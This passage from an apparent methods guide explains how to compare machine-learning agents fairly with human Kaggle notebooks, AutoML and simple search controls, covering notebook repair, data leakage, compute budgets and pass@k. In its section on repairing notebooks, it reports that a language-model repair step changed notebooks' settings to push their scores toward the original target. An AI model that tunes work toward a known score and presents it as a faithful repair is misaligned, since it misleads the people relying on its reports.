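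*SEMPIPES* (Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter, 2026) ran Kaggle notebooks and agent-written pipelines five times each on the same tasks. On house prices, the better of two notebooks had an error of 0.158 and the pipeline written by the agent AIDE had 0.165. The spreads were 0.03 and 0.04, so the gap could easily be noise unless a paired test, which compares the two run by run, shows otherwise. On predicting Scrabble players' ratings, the notebook clearly won, with an error of 176 against AIDE's 255 and a spread of about 25 for each. These experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model, so they are more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about current agents.

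### When an old notebook no longer runs

Most old notebooks need repairs. Jin and colleagues tried to re-run 12,106 notebooks from the 75 competitions in MLE-bench. These should have been fairly easy cases, because all had run successfully on Kaggle in ten minutes or less and none used outside data. Only 26% reproduced their original scores in a recent Kaggle environment. More than half hit errors and produced no submission file.

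The 26% is a rough figure because of how Jin and colleagues defined success. They ran each notebook up to ten times and counted it as reproduced if a statistical test found no significant difference between the new scores and the original. Where every run gave the same score, they allowed a difference of up to 10%. A notebook with erratic scores can pass easily because the variation makes a real difference harder to detect. A sound notebook can also fail, because its original score came from Kaggle's test data and the new ones from MLE-bench's.

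When Jin and colleagues tried to fix this by installing the libraries that were current when each author submitted their notebook, the share that reproduced fell to 12%. They had to reconstruct each old environment from library release dates, so their result doesn't show that a saved copy of the original environment would fail.

Studies of notebooks outside Kaggle have found similar problems. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) cites work by Pimentel and others in which 24% of notebooks ran and 4% reproduced their original output. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) reports that over 81.5% fail when run unchanged, but only 21.3% are beyond repair. The other failing notebooks may just need a missing input file or a suitable environment.

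A notebook crash is very weak evidence about the quality of the human solution, and it should never count as a win for the agent. The researcher should set a limit on repair time in advance, perhaps one working day per notebook. If the repair fails, the researcher should use the next notebook under the selection rule and report how many notebooks failed.

Many repairs are small. A notebook from the fast.ai deep-learning course fails in both its original Kaggle environment and the latest one, but *Kaggle tips for running fast.ai notebooks in 2025* gets it working in the latest by rewriting one cell. Jin and colleagues describe a notebook from a 2021 practice contest that stopped working because a newer version of the XGBoost library requires class labels to start at 0. The contest's labels ran from 1 to 7, and renumbering them solved the problem. The notebook had an accuracy of 0.875 on Kaggle,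 and the repaired version reached 0.938 on MLE-bench's split. Either the new library or the new test set could explain the rise. An agent with an accuracy of 0.90 on that split would beat the notebook's Kaggle score but lose to the repaired notebook.

Language models can do much of the work of repairing notebooks cheaply. Jin and colleagues built a system that runs a notebook, passes the errors and the score to a language model and tries the model's fix, up to 16 times. They applied it to 8,210 notebooks that had failed to reproduce. It restored 40.1% of them with GPT-5.2, at an average cost of $0.65 per notebook attempted, and 44.9% with GPT-OSS-120b, a cheaper open model.

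However, some of the restored notebooks were no longer the same solution. Annotators compared a sample of notebooks before and after repair, and judged 71.5% of GPT-5.2's repairs to be functionally equivalent to the original, but only 52.7% of GPT-OSS-120b's. If the samples are representative, GPT-5.2 faithfully repaired about 29% of the notebooks and GPT-OSS-120b about 24%, so GPT-5.2 did better even though it restored fewer notebooks overall. Nearly half of the mismatches came from a step in which the model could change the notebook's settings to bring its score closer to the original score. A person or language model repairing a notebook for use as a baseline should only fix errors, and should not see the target score or the agent's score.

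### Leakage in human notebooks

A notebook that runs may still use information it shouldn't, a problem called data leakage. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that detects leakage by analysing code without running it. One kind, preprocessing leakage, occurs when the code uses test data to prepare the training data, for example by combining the two before calculating an average or rescaling a column.

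The program found preprocessing leakage in 56.1% of 312 top-voted Kaggle notebooks and 55.8% of 358 recent ones, so votes don't indicate cleaner code. All the notebooks came from two contests popular with beginners, on Titanic survivors and house prices, so the rates may not apply to Kaggle as a whole. The program also found some kind of leakage in 29.6% of 107,603 GitHub notebooks. In a hand-checked sample, 97.6% of its warnings were correct, but it caught only 67.8% of the leaks, which suggests that the true rates are higher.

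Leakage may not change the score much. Yang and colleagues often saw little or no difference in accuracy in experiments with notebooks from their collection, but so many were hard to re-run that they could not test this systematically. The effect can be larger in expert solutions that deliberately exploit the test data. Tschalzev and colleagues found that six of their ten expert solutions used the test set's input columns, but not the answers. In three of those contests, none of their models reached the top 1% without using those columns.

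Kaggle competitors usually receive the test features in advance, so the comparison is fair if the agent does too. But the result is less relevant to a company that must make predictions about new customers one at a time. To support a claim about that kind of work, the researcher should withhold the test features from both the agent and the notebook until training is over.

### Reporting an original and an updated version

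A repaired notebook still relies on the tools of its time. The researcher can also update it, for instance by replacing an old pretrained network with a current one or switching to a newer library. Comparing the agent with both versions shows whether it beats what a person built with the tools then available, and whether it still wins when that person's ideas are implemented with today's tools.

Tschalzev and colleagues tried CatBoost, a relatively new decision-tree library, with the same simple data preparation in ten contests. It reached top ranks in three contests from 2015 to 2017 where competitors had needed a lot of manual work on the features. An agent that beats an old notebook in one of these contests may therefore have won because it used CatBoost. But in six of the ten contests, newer tools could not reach the top without human effort. In a 2019 contest on predicting bank customers'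 transactions, the best single model beat 52% of the leaderboard with simple preparation and 96% with an expert's features. A good update of an old notebook therefore keeps the human's features and replaces the model.

It is harder to decide whether to tune the notebook for the new split. The agent may spend 24 hours finding settings that suit the new training data, while the notebook's settings were chosen for the old data. The best solution is to leave the original version's settings alone and tune the updated version, using validation data from the new training set and a search budget fixed in advance.

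An updated notebook is no longer a purely human result from the time of the contest, and a determined researcher could keep improving it until it beat the agent. A poor update is probably the greater risk in practice, because the agent's developers often run the comparison and have little incentive to update a rival solution well. An outside expert or the notebook's author would be a better choice. Whoever updates it should work from a list of permitted changes, written before the agent's results are known, and record the hours spent.

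For the invented parcel contest, a good summary of the results might read: "The agent averaged an AUC of 0.850 over five runs. The best-scoring public notebook, retrained on the same data, averaged 0.857 unchanged and 0.863 after an outside data scientist spent four hours replacing its decision-tree library and tuning the new model."

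## Adding automated controls: AutoML, single prompts and simple search

A human baseline shows how good an agent's result is, but not what produced it. In the invented parcel contest, suppose the agent's makers improve it until it averages an AUC of 0.866, ahead of the updated notebook's 0.863. The agent's new search method may be responsible, but any modern decision-tree library might do as well on these data, or the language model might write an equally good solution at its first attempt. The makers can test this by running simpler methods on the same task. The table sets out a ladder of such automated controls, with invented scores.

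| Method | What it shows | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosting library, default settings | What a good library achieves without tuning | 0.848 |
| AutoML, given the agent's hours | What automatic tuning and combining of models add | 0.862 |
| One call to the language model | What the model can write without seeing any results | 0.845 |
| Best of N separate calls | What repeated attempts add | 0.857 |
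| Greedy loop | What building on earlier results adds | 0.865 |
| Full agent | What the rest of the agent's design adds | 0.866 |

Gradient boosting, a common first choice for tabular data, trains a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The greedy loop prompts the language model for one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation score improves.

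With these scores, the agent beats the notebook, but its makers couldn't attribute the improvement to their search method, because a greedy loop scores almost as well. AutoML also beats the unchanged notebook (0.857), so a company with similar data might not need a language model.

Each control adds one ingredient to the previous one, except that the single call replaces AutoML rather than adding to it. All of them need the same training data, grader and hardware as the agent. When a control samples N solutions and keeps the best, N should be the number of calls that fit within the agent's budget, including the time to run each script. The researcher must choose the best solution by validation score, not test score. A single call often returns a script that crashes, so the researcher should decide beforehand whether to allow repairs, and count each repair as a call.

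Few published comparisons include every control, but *SAGE* (2026), which presents a fraud-detection agent, comes close. Its baselines are two AutoML systems (one with about as much time as the agent), a single call to Claude Opus 4.7, three human data scientists and a random search. The random search keeps the algorithm and input features that the agent chose and tries random settings for as many rounds as the agent used, so it tests only whether the agent tunes better than chance. *SAGE* has no best-of-N control, so a win over the single call could reflect the agent's extra attempts.

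### Default settings and AutoML

Default settings can explain a gain that seems to come from the language model. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examines a language model that suggests hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training starts. The model seemed to find good settings for tabular data unusually quickly, but it started from a good default. When ordinary search software started from the same default, it caught up within a few evaluations and then overtook the model. The model's own suggestions added at most 0.4 percentage points to the validation score and made no measurable difference on held-out data.

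AutoML is usually a stronger baseline than a default model, but *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) cites work by Knauer and others in which AutoML often failed to beat simple baselines on small datasets. An agent that beats AutoML on a few hundred rows could therefore still do worse than a much simpler method.

Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, used such controls to find out which part of the work to give an agent. They first tried a greedy loop in which the agent edited a neural network's code for 50 steps. On four datasets, this loop did 0.1% worse on average than ordinary tuning software with 50 trials, and it cost $20–50 per dataset.

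They then gave the agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, the narrower job of writing alternative pieces of code for a model, such as new ways to prepare the inputs or train the network, without seeing any of the datasets. The tuning software chose among these pieces and set the numerical hyperparameters. On the same four datasets, this combination did 1.3% better than ordinary tuning. The agent's work cost about $10 per type of model because it could be reused on every dataset.

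The main test covered 45 datasets and five types of model. For most model types, the control was the same model, tuned with the same number of trials over its authors' recommended search space. The agent's additions improved LightGBM, a gradient-boosting library, by 0.8% on average and the neural networks by 0.5%. Gains reached about 2% on small and medium-sized datasets that involved predicting a number, but mostly disappeared on large ones. RealMLP, a neural network whose authors had already tuned its defaults across many datasets, gained almost nothing. A developer who tested the agent only against poorly chosen defaults would therefore overestimate its value.

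The comparison is not entirely even. The agent's code can be slower, so the same number of trials took up to 2.4 times as long, depending on the model. For TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tables, the agent's version was tuned over 100 trials while the control was not tuned, so some of the 0.5% gain from the agent's version may come from tuning.

Sergazinov and colleagues also ran AutoGluon, Amazon's open-source AutoML library, for four hours per dataset. AutoGluon trains 110 preset models from seven families, trains further models on their predictions and averages the results. It beat every model that the agent had extended, even when they combined many versions of each. But adding two of the agent's extended models to AutoGluon improved its results. Two of the extended models also beat AutoGluon on TabArena, a benchmark with different rules for combining models. The agent therefore seems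 more useful as a source of new components for AutoML than as a replacement for it.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) found that a similar division of labour worked best. It gave nine tuning methods 24 hours of GPU time each, and the best was a hybrid in which a language model could see the internal state of a classical optimiser. Classical methods beat language-model agents when both searched the same fixed set of options. The language models had at most 27 billion parameters, so a stronger model might benefit less from the classical optimiser.

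### AgentGA and its controls

*AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) tests an agent alongside several controls that use the same language model. AgentGA launches three agents at a time, each in a fresh workspace, and prompts each to run three new experiments. In later rounds, most agents inherit a copy of an earlier agent's files, including its code, notes and results. An agent's solution replaces the best one so far in its slot only if its validation score is better. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no improvement.

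The test used 16 Kaggle competitions on tabular data, 11 of them Playground contests. Kaggle scored every method's final predictions, so the ranks are relative to the original leaderboards. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, except in the published AIDE result.

| Method | Human entries beaten, on average |
|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo, as published | 51.38% |
| AIDE | 57.61% |
| AutoGluon | 57.89% |
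| One long-running agent | 61.20% |
| AgentGA without inheritance, same stopping rule | 65.76% |
| AgentGA without inheritance, all 20 rounds | 67.25% |
| AgentGA | 71.13% |

AgentGA ranked above AIDE in 14 of the 16 competitions. If the two systems were equally good, each competition would be like a coin toss, and a sign test gives the probability that AgentGA would win at least 14. Of the 2^16 = 65,536 equally likely outcomes, 137 include at least 14 wins (120 with exactly 14, 16 with 15 and one with 16). The probability is therefore 0.0021, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

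The sign test ignores the size of each win, which makes it useful when one result could distort an average. AgentGA's mean lead over AutoGluon is 13.2 points, almost the same as its 13.5-point lead over AIDE, but it beat AutoGluon in only 11 of the 16 competitions. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.105, so the evidence is much weaker. In a contest on predicting demand for rental bikes, AgentGA beat 93% of the entries and AutoGluon beat 9%. Without that contest, the mean lead over AutoGluon falls to 8.5 points. Tan and colleagues used AutoGluon's highest-quality preset but don't give its running time, so it is unclear whether it had as much time as AgentGA.

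The sign test also can't show why AgentGA beat AIDE. AIDE ran at its default of 20 steps per competition and used roughly a thousandth of AgentGA's tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they gave both systems the same model but not the same compute. AIDE might have closed some of the gap with a longer run.

The control without inheritance is more informative. Every agent starts from scratch, and each slot keeps its best solution. This is best-of-N with whole agent runs instead of single calls. Over all 20 rounds, the control beat AIDE by 9.6 points, about 70% of AgentGA's lead over AIDE. Most of that lead therefore doesn't require inheritance, and some of it may come from the extra compute.

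Inheritance accounts for at most the remaining 3.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.1 to 9.8, so the true effect could be zero. The gap is larger (5.4 points) when both versions follow AgentGA's stopping rule, but then the control stops much sooner and runs fewer than half as many experiments. Tan and colleagues also found a statistically significant trend from the single agent to the control to AgentGA (p = 0.0061), which supports the overall ordering but doesn't establish that inheritance helps.

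Inheritance appears far more effective in results from within AgentGA than in the separate control. Within AgentGA, agents that inherited files beat the best solution in their slot 70.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for agents that started from scratch. These rates are not a fair comparison, because an agent that starts with a good solution needs only a small improvement to beat it, while one that starts from nothing must first catch up. The separate control avoids this problem by comparing complete searches, with and without inheritance, on the final leaderboard.

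The control with one long-running agent has a different weakness. Tan and colleagues asked the agent to run 180 experiments, as many as AgentGA could run in total, but in 14 of the 16 competitions it stopped early, after a median of about 22. AgentGA ran 4.7 times as many experiments overall and spent 20.7 times as much on model calls. When Tan and colleagues compared the two at the single agent's number of experiments, AgentGA had the better validation score in 3 of 13 comparable competitions and the worse score in 8. AgentGA's main advantage is that it keeps running experiments after the single agent would have stopped. Typing "Continue" whenever the single agent stops, as the testers at DrivenData did, would be a useful extra control.

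### Repeated attempts and greedy search

Other studies have found that simple search can compete with elaborate designs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares two simple methods with evolutionary systems, which keep a population of programs and use a language model to change and recombine them. One simple method generates many programs independently and keeps the best. The other prompts the model with some earlier programs that ran successfully and has it write new ones. With equal budgets, at least one simple method matched or beat the evolutionary system in every setting. Choosing the better of two controls gives them a slight advantage, but the result still shows that much of the evolutionary systems' added complexity may be unnecessary.

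The finding doesn't hold everywhere. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that those simple methods did worse than leading evolutionary systems on the three problems it tested, although its own simple method was competitive. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared evolution with repeated prompting for writing programs that control mobile networks. With the same model and 64 proposals each, evolution kept improving while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. The strength of best-of-N as a control therefore varies by task, and developers need to run it on their own tasks, as Google did when it evaluated ERA, its system for writing scientific software.

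The greedy loop is often harder to beat. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as making a model more private or more robust. Each agent started from working code and tried to improve it. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each had 100 steps per task, where a step is one run of the validation test. Zou and colleagues repeated every task three times and measured each agent's improvement as

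max(0, (agent's score − starting score) / (best possible score − worst possible score))

For example, raising accuracy from 60% to 70% counts as 0.10. The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of candidate solutions in four stages, had the highest mean, at 0.193. A greedy loop called Autoresearch scored 0.192. The other four agents scored between 0.132 and 0.178, so most of the elaborate agents did worse than Autoresearch, the simplest one.

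The tree search and the greedy loop nearly tied overall, but their results differed widely on some tasks. On a task about learning from unlabelled images, the tree search improved the starting code by 0.113 and the greedy loop by only 0.003. On a task about training with privacy guarantees, the greedy loop gained 0.054 and the tree search gained nothing. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search does well when many small changes help, and stalls when most changes fail. To test this, they built an agent that starts with greedy search and explores several branches once progress stops. It scored 0.208 on the same 18 tasks. But they designed it after seeing how the other agents had done on those tasks, so it needs a test on new ones.

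An agent's search method is also only part of its design. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) separate the search policy, which chooses the solution to work on next, from the operators, which are the language model's instructions for writing, repairing or improving a solution. They tested combinations of the two on MLE-bench Lite. With AIDE's operators, evolutionary search and Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes explores branches that look less promising, did no better than AIDE's greedy search.

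Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators. The new versions prompted the model for simple solutions first and more complex ones later. They also showed it only closely related attempts, to encourage variety. With DeepSeek-R1 and greedy search, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching from greedy search to Monte Carlo tree search then raised it to about 47%.

Toledo and colleagues conclude that developers should judge search policies and operators together. Their results support this, because a developer who tested tree search only with AIDE's operators would have dismissed it. But the operators had a much larger effect than the search policy, which gained only about 1.5 points even with the better operators. The agents' ranking also changed over the 24 hours, and they were about level after ten hours.

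The point also matters for FML-bench, where a Monte Carlo tree search agent from Toledo and colleagues' project tied for last place. Zou and colleagues had removed each agent's own code editor and some supporting parts, and they warn that this may understate what the complete agents can do. Agents should share parts when the claim is about a search method, but should run as their developers intended when it is about a finished product.

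### Separating the model from the scaffold

When a new agent uses both a new scaffold and a new language model, comparing it with an older agent can't show which made the difference. Running every scaffold with every model can. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, did this with three scaffolds and two of Google's Gemini models. The scaffolds included AIRA-dojo, from Toledo and colleagues' project, and the new one, MARS. Each combination attempted all 75 MLE-bench competitions three times, with 24 hours on one A100 GPU per attempt.

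| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% | 9.3 points |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% | 13.4 points |
| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% | 12.9 points |

In the table, replacing AIDE with MARS adds 20.0 points with the older model and 23.6 with the newer one. MARS with the newer model scores 32.9 points higher than AIDE with the older one, and the scaffold accounts for roughly two-thirds of that difference. The model accounts for the rest, so crediting the scaffold with all 32.9 points would be a mistake. The split depends slightly on which change is counted first, because MARS seems to benefit more from the newer model than AIDE does. That extra benefit is 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.4, so it could easily be noise.

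A bigger budget is unlikely to explain the scaffold's whole gain. In a 24-hour comparison, MARS cost about one and a half times as much as AIRA-dojo. But a four-hour version of MARS, which cost a quarter as much as AIRA-dojo, still won more medals (28.4% against 24.4%).

Developers who can't test every combination of model and scaffold should at least run the new scaffold and a greedy loop with the same model. They shouldn't assume a newer model improves every scaffold. In Toledo and colleagues' experiments, AIDE won more medals with o1-preview than with the newer o3.

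Reusing an older agent's published score saves money but makes a weak control. AgentGA beats the published AIDE result by 19.8 points, but its lead shrinks by nearly a third, to 13.5 points, against a new run of AIDE using the same model as AgentGA.

Even a published score from the same model can be too low to serve as a fair baseline. When Toledo and colleagues re-ran AIDE with o1-preview in their own software environment, its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from the published 35.2% to 45.9%. They had improved the environment and used a much faster GPU, but they left AIDE's search method unchanged. The 45.9% is about the same as the 45.5% that their new operators achieved with greedy search and DeepSeek-R1. If they had compared the new operators only with the published AIDE score, the operators would have appeared to add about ten percentage points.

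## Counting the whole budget: time, attempts, model calls and human work

An agent should have the same budget as the control or person it competes with, but human experts mostly use working time, while agents mostly use model calls and GPU time. Researchers therefore need to add up what each side used before they can call a comparison fair.

### An invented ledger

Suppose the delivery company from the parcel contest hires an expert, who works for 40 hours and uses 60 GPU-hours. It also runs an agent eight times, for 24 hours each time, on one GPU per run.

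| Cost | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 40 hours at $80 = $3,200 | $0 |
| GPU time | 60 GPU-hours at $1 = $60 | 8 × 24 = 192 GPU-hours at $1 = $192 |
| Model calls | $0 | 8 × $50 = $400 |
| Total | $3,260 | $592 |

The expert costs 5.5 times as much as the agent, but the agent uses 3.2 times as many GPU-hours. If the agent wins, its makers could accurately emphasize its lower cost, and critics its greater use of compute. In elapsed time, the expert needs a working week, while the agent needs one day with eight GPUs or eight days with one.

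"Matched budgets" means little unless the researcher names the unit. If the expert and the agent each get $592, the expert can work for only seven hours and use 32 GPU-hours. If each gets $3,260, the agent can make 44 runs. If each gets 60 GPU-hours, the agent can complete only two runs.

The best unit depends on the claim. A company choosing between an expert and an agent cares mainly about money and deadlines. A researcher who wants to know which of two agents searches more efficiently should match GPU-hours (on the same kind of GPU) or the number of experiments. In either case, the report should list each amount separately, because readers can't work out GPU-hours or human hours from a dollar total.

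### Costs the ledger leaves out

The agent's column lists no human work, but agents rarely run without any. Someone has to prepare the data, write the task description, restart crashed runs and check the final submission. Three hours of this work at $80 an hour would raise the agent's cost to $832.

Runs that crash or produce nothing useful belong in the total too. If three of the agent's eight runs fail, the company still pays for eight. The same applies to the expert's abandoned experiments and, in a study with recruited experts, to people who give up before submitting anything.

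The cost of developing the scaffold is harder to allocate. If engineers spent 500 hours building it, their work would cost $40,000 at the expert's rate. Charging all of that to a single contest would make the agent far more expensive than the expert, but spreading it over 1,000 tasks would add $40 to each. The expert's education is a similar fixed cost, and nobody charges it to one contest. It makes sense to leave both out of the cost per task and report the development work separately.

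The one exception is if the developers ran the agent on the parcel contest, looked at the results and rewrote its prompts. That work would be part of the search for a good parcel solution, so the trial runs and the engineers' hours would belong in the agent's budget for that contest.

Feedback is also a resource. In a two-month Kaggle contest that allows five scored submissions a day, entrants can see up to 300 public leaderboard scores, while agents on MLE-bench see none. Agents in a live contest get the same feedback as everyone else, and their developers should report how many scored submissions the agents made.

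A public notebook may train in 20 minutes, but its author may have spent weeks finding the right features and models. An agent's 24 hours include its search for a solution, so they should be compared with all the author's work, and the notebook's 20 minutes with the running time of the agent's final script. Few authors record their hours. The dates of a notebook's saved versions show roughly when the work began and ended, but not how much of that time the author spent on it. If the author can't supply an estimate, the researcher should report the human search time as unknown. An agent that read the notebook before it started also benefited from the author's search.

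### Budgets allowed and budgets used

A time limit shows only the most time an agent could have used. *1GC-7RC* (2026) gave coding agents between 40 and 120 minutes for each of seven machine-learning tasks. Most agents typically used all their time, but OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, used only 50.15% of it on average.

Longer projects have the same problem. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) could check their remaining time, computing budget and tokens at any moment, but they left most of each unused. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. The agents may have stopped early because language models learn from human writing and so misjudge how much an agent can do in an hour.

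Some testers tell an agent to carry on if it stops before reaching its limit. According to a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, another benchmark, testers manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. This is reasonable if the other agents get the same treatment. An agent that stops early reaches its score using less than the full budget, but it might have scored higher if prompted to continue, so a report should give both the limit and the amount used.

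Equal time limits may also require changes to the agents. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) compares four agents on 15 medical tasks, with 12 hours per run. AIDE has a cap on its number of iterations, and The AI Scientist v2 has a quota for each of its four stages, so either could have stopped long before 12 hours. *Auto-MD-bench* therefore raised AIDE's cap and divided The AI Scientist's 12 hours among its stages in proportion to the original quotas. The AgentGA test did not adjust AIDE in this way.

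### More time and more attempts on MLE-bench

The first MLE-bench experiments, in 2024, measured how much a bigger budget helps. The models are now far out of date, but the experiments still illustrate the two main ways to use a bigger budget, which are to run an agent for longer or to run it several separate times.

For the longer run, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o in AIDE 100 hours per competition instead of 24, and raised the maximum number of solutions from 500 to 5,000. The medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, so the agent won about a third more medals with roughly four times as many hours. It won a large share of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly after that. The number of medals fell at some points because AIDE's imperfect method of choosing its best solution sometimes replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one.

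Separate attempts appeared to help more. o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each and in 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o reached 17.0% with six attempts, so it would have looked about as good as o1-preview in a comparison that gave o1-preview only one.

These figures use a measure called pass@k, the expected share of competitions in which at least one of k attempts earns a medal. Suppose the agent makes n runs at a competition and c of them earn medals. The estimate for that competition is

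1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts all the possible groups of k runs, and the numerator counts the groups with no medal in them. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random group of k runs contains no medal, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one. Averaging over all the competitions gives pass@k for the benchmark.

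Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times on each competition. If two of the 16 runs earn medals, the single-attempt rate is 2/16, or 12.5%. The estimated chance that at least one of eight attempts earns a medal is 1 − C(14, 8)/C(16, 8) = 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 76.7%. This estimate is more reliable than making only eight runs and checking whether any earned a medal, because it averages over every possible group of eight from the 16 runs.

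The benchmark-wide result is much lower than this example because medals are spread unevenly across competitions. If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance of a medal on every attempt at every competition, eight attempts would yield at least one medal in 1 − 0.831^8, or 77%, of competitions, but the actual figure was 34.1%. The agent must have won medals often in some competitions and almost never in many others. Extra attempts help most in the competitions between these extremes, so the benefit of eight attempts on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

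### Choosing the best attempt without the test answers

In a presentation of the benchmark, Chan and colleagues justify counting several attempts on the grounds that people can run an agent many times and pick the best result when a task has an automatic metric. But pass@k picks the best attempt by its test score, which a user wouldn't have on a new problem. An agent gets credit for a medal even if its own validation scores would have led it to submit a different file. The 34.1% is therefore an upper limit on what a user could have achieved by running o1-preview eight times and submitting one file.

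The 100-hour experiment, in contrast, graded the solution that AIDE itself chose, so the two experiments can't show whether several short runs are a better use of time than one long run.

Choosing a solution by its test score also inflates the reported result, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose eight solutions to the parcel problem all have a true AUC of 0.850, and chance differences on the test set give their scores a standard deviation of 0.002. The highest of the eight scores will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations above the true value, so a developer who picks it will report about 0.853. If the developer picks by validation score instead, the winner's test score will still be a fair estimate of its true AUC.

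*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* measures how far an agent's ranking falls when it chooses a submission without seeing test scores. The paper tested several ways for GLM 5.2, an open model, to use 24 hours on each of 29 MLE-bench competitions. With best-of-N, the submission with the best validation score ranked an average of 6.8 percentile points below the one with the best test score. The gap was 1.9 points when the agent worked in one continuous session.

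A likely reason is that an agent in a continuous session reuses the same validation procedure, so its scores are comparable. Agents that start from scratch may each split the data differently, and a high score can then just reflect an easy split. Researchers who use best-of-N as a control should therefore give every attempt the same validation data, or the control will look weaker than it is.

The selection rule can also change how well an agent's design appears to work. On 14 of the competitions, a single agent won medals in 55.7% of attempts, while three agents that shared a machine and exchanged messages won medals in only 33.3%. With oracle selection, the figures would have been 60.4% and 53.0%, a much smaller gap, because the team of three found many good solutions but often failed to submit them.

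The researcher should write down the rule for choosing the final submission before anyone sees a test score, and then grade only the submission chosen under that rule. The same rule should apply to the expert. If the expert must name one final submission, the agent must too, however many attempts it has made.

### Results over a range of budgets

In METR's 2024 RE-Bench study, agents outscored recruited experts when both had two hours, but experts did better at longer budgets. Reporting only one budget would have hidden this reversal. Much stronger agents have appeared since, so the point at which experts overtake them, if they still do, has probably moved. A new comparison should measure several budgets instead of relying on the old crossover.

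The simplest way to present such results is to plot curves of score against budget. If the expert's curve is still rising steeply when the study ends, readers can see that a longer study might have had a different winner. A second plot of score against dollars is also useful, because two hours of an expert's time can cost a very different amount from two hours of an agent's.

A time curve need not take much more work to produce than a single result. In their 100-hour experiment, Chan and colleagues saved the agent's best solution every hour and graded the copies afterwards. Researchers can do the same with an expert's work. However, an agent or person who expects 100 hours may start with a slow, ambitious approach, so a copy saved after two hours may be worse than what they would have produced with a two-hour deadline. If the claim involves short deadlines, separate short runs are better.

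*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested very short budgets, with separate runs for each time limit. Ten open models attempted four Kaggle contests on tabular data in 4, 10 or 20 minutes. Each model had five successful runs per contest and time limit. The extra time often made little difference. In a contest on predicting which bank customers would leave, the highest median AUC of any model was 0.9267 with 4 minutes and 0.9280 with 20. In a contest on forecasting foot traffic, MiniMax-M2.1's error was 2% lower with 20 minutes than with 4.

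Each combination of model and contest gives one curve with three points. In 23 of the 40 curves, the median score never got worse as the time limit increased. If time made no difference, only about seven curves would have improved at every step, because that is one of the six possible orders of three scores. The other 17 curves got worse at least once, perhaps partly because five runs are too few to give a stable median.

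The results don't isolate the effect of time, because Pinchuk changed the agents' instructions along with the time limit. The 20-minute instructions included advice to focus on XGBoost, a gradient-boosting library, and some of the improvement may come from that advice. A cleaner test would change only the stated time limit.

The average curve in TML-bench could also rise because one model got worse. To combine contests with different metrics, Pinchuk rescaled the scores so that the best model at each time limit in each contest got 1 and the worst got 0. Suppose a model has an error of 0.070, the best model has 0.065 and the worst has 0.075. The first model's rescaled score is 0.5. If the worst model's error rises to 0.115, the first model's score jumps to 0.9, although its predictions are no better. This could have affected the foot-traffic contest, where one model had a median error of 0.108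 at 20 minutes and the best had 0.065. To compare budgets, researchers should use a scale that stays fixed, such as the original metric or the percentile rank on the human leaderboard.

### Equal GPU-hours and unequal model bills

Two agents can have identical hardware and time limits and still cost very different amounts to run. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a team of nine agents with Autoresearch, the greedy loop that did well on FML-bench. The AutoScientists agents propose experiments, criticise each other's ideas and share a record of what failed. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 24 biomedical prediction tasks. Each had one H100, a fast data-centre GPU, for 16 hours on each of the four imaging tasks and four hours on each of the others, a total of 144 GPU-hours per system.

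AutoScientists beat 74.4% of leaderboard entries on average and Autoresearch beat 66.1%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the computing budget for experiments but not language model use, and they publish an estimated model bill for every task. The table shows the total bill for each type of task.

| Type of task | Autoresearch: model bill | Autoresearch: entries beaten | AutoScientists: model bill | AutoScientists: entries beaten |
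|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical imaging (4) | $431 | 39.6% | $1,186 | 45.8% |
| Drug discovery (9) | $161 | 46.2% | $1,301 | 64.5% |
| Protein engineering (6) | $150 | 97.0% | $789 | 97.0% |
| Single-cell biology (5) | $168 | 86.0% | $709 | 88.0% |
| All (24) | $910 | 66.1% | $3,985 | 74.4% |

AutoScientists' total bill was 4.4 times Autoresearch's. Its biggest lead was in drug discovery, where it spent eight times as much on model calls. In protein engineering, it spent five times as much and beat the same share of entries, although Autoresearch had left little room for improvement there. The bills exclude GPU time. If an H100 cost $3 an hour, 144 hours would add $432 to each bill, and AutoScientists would cost 3.3 times as much overall.

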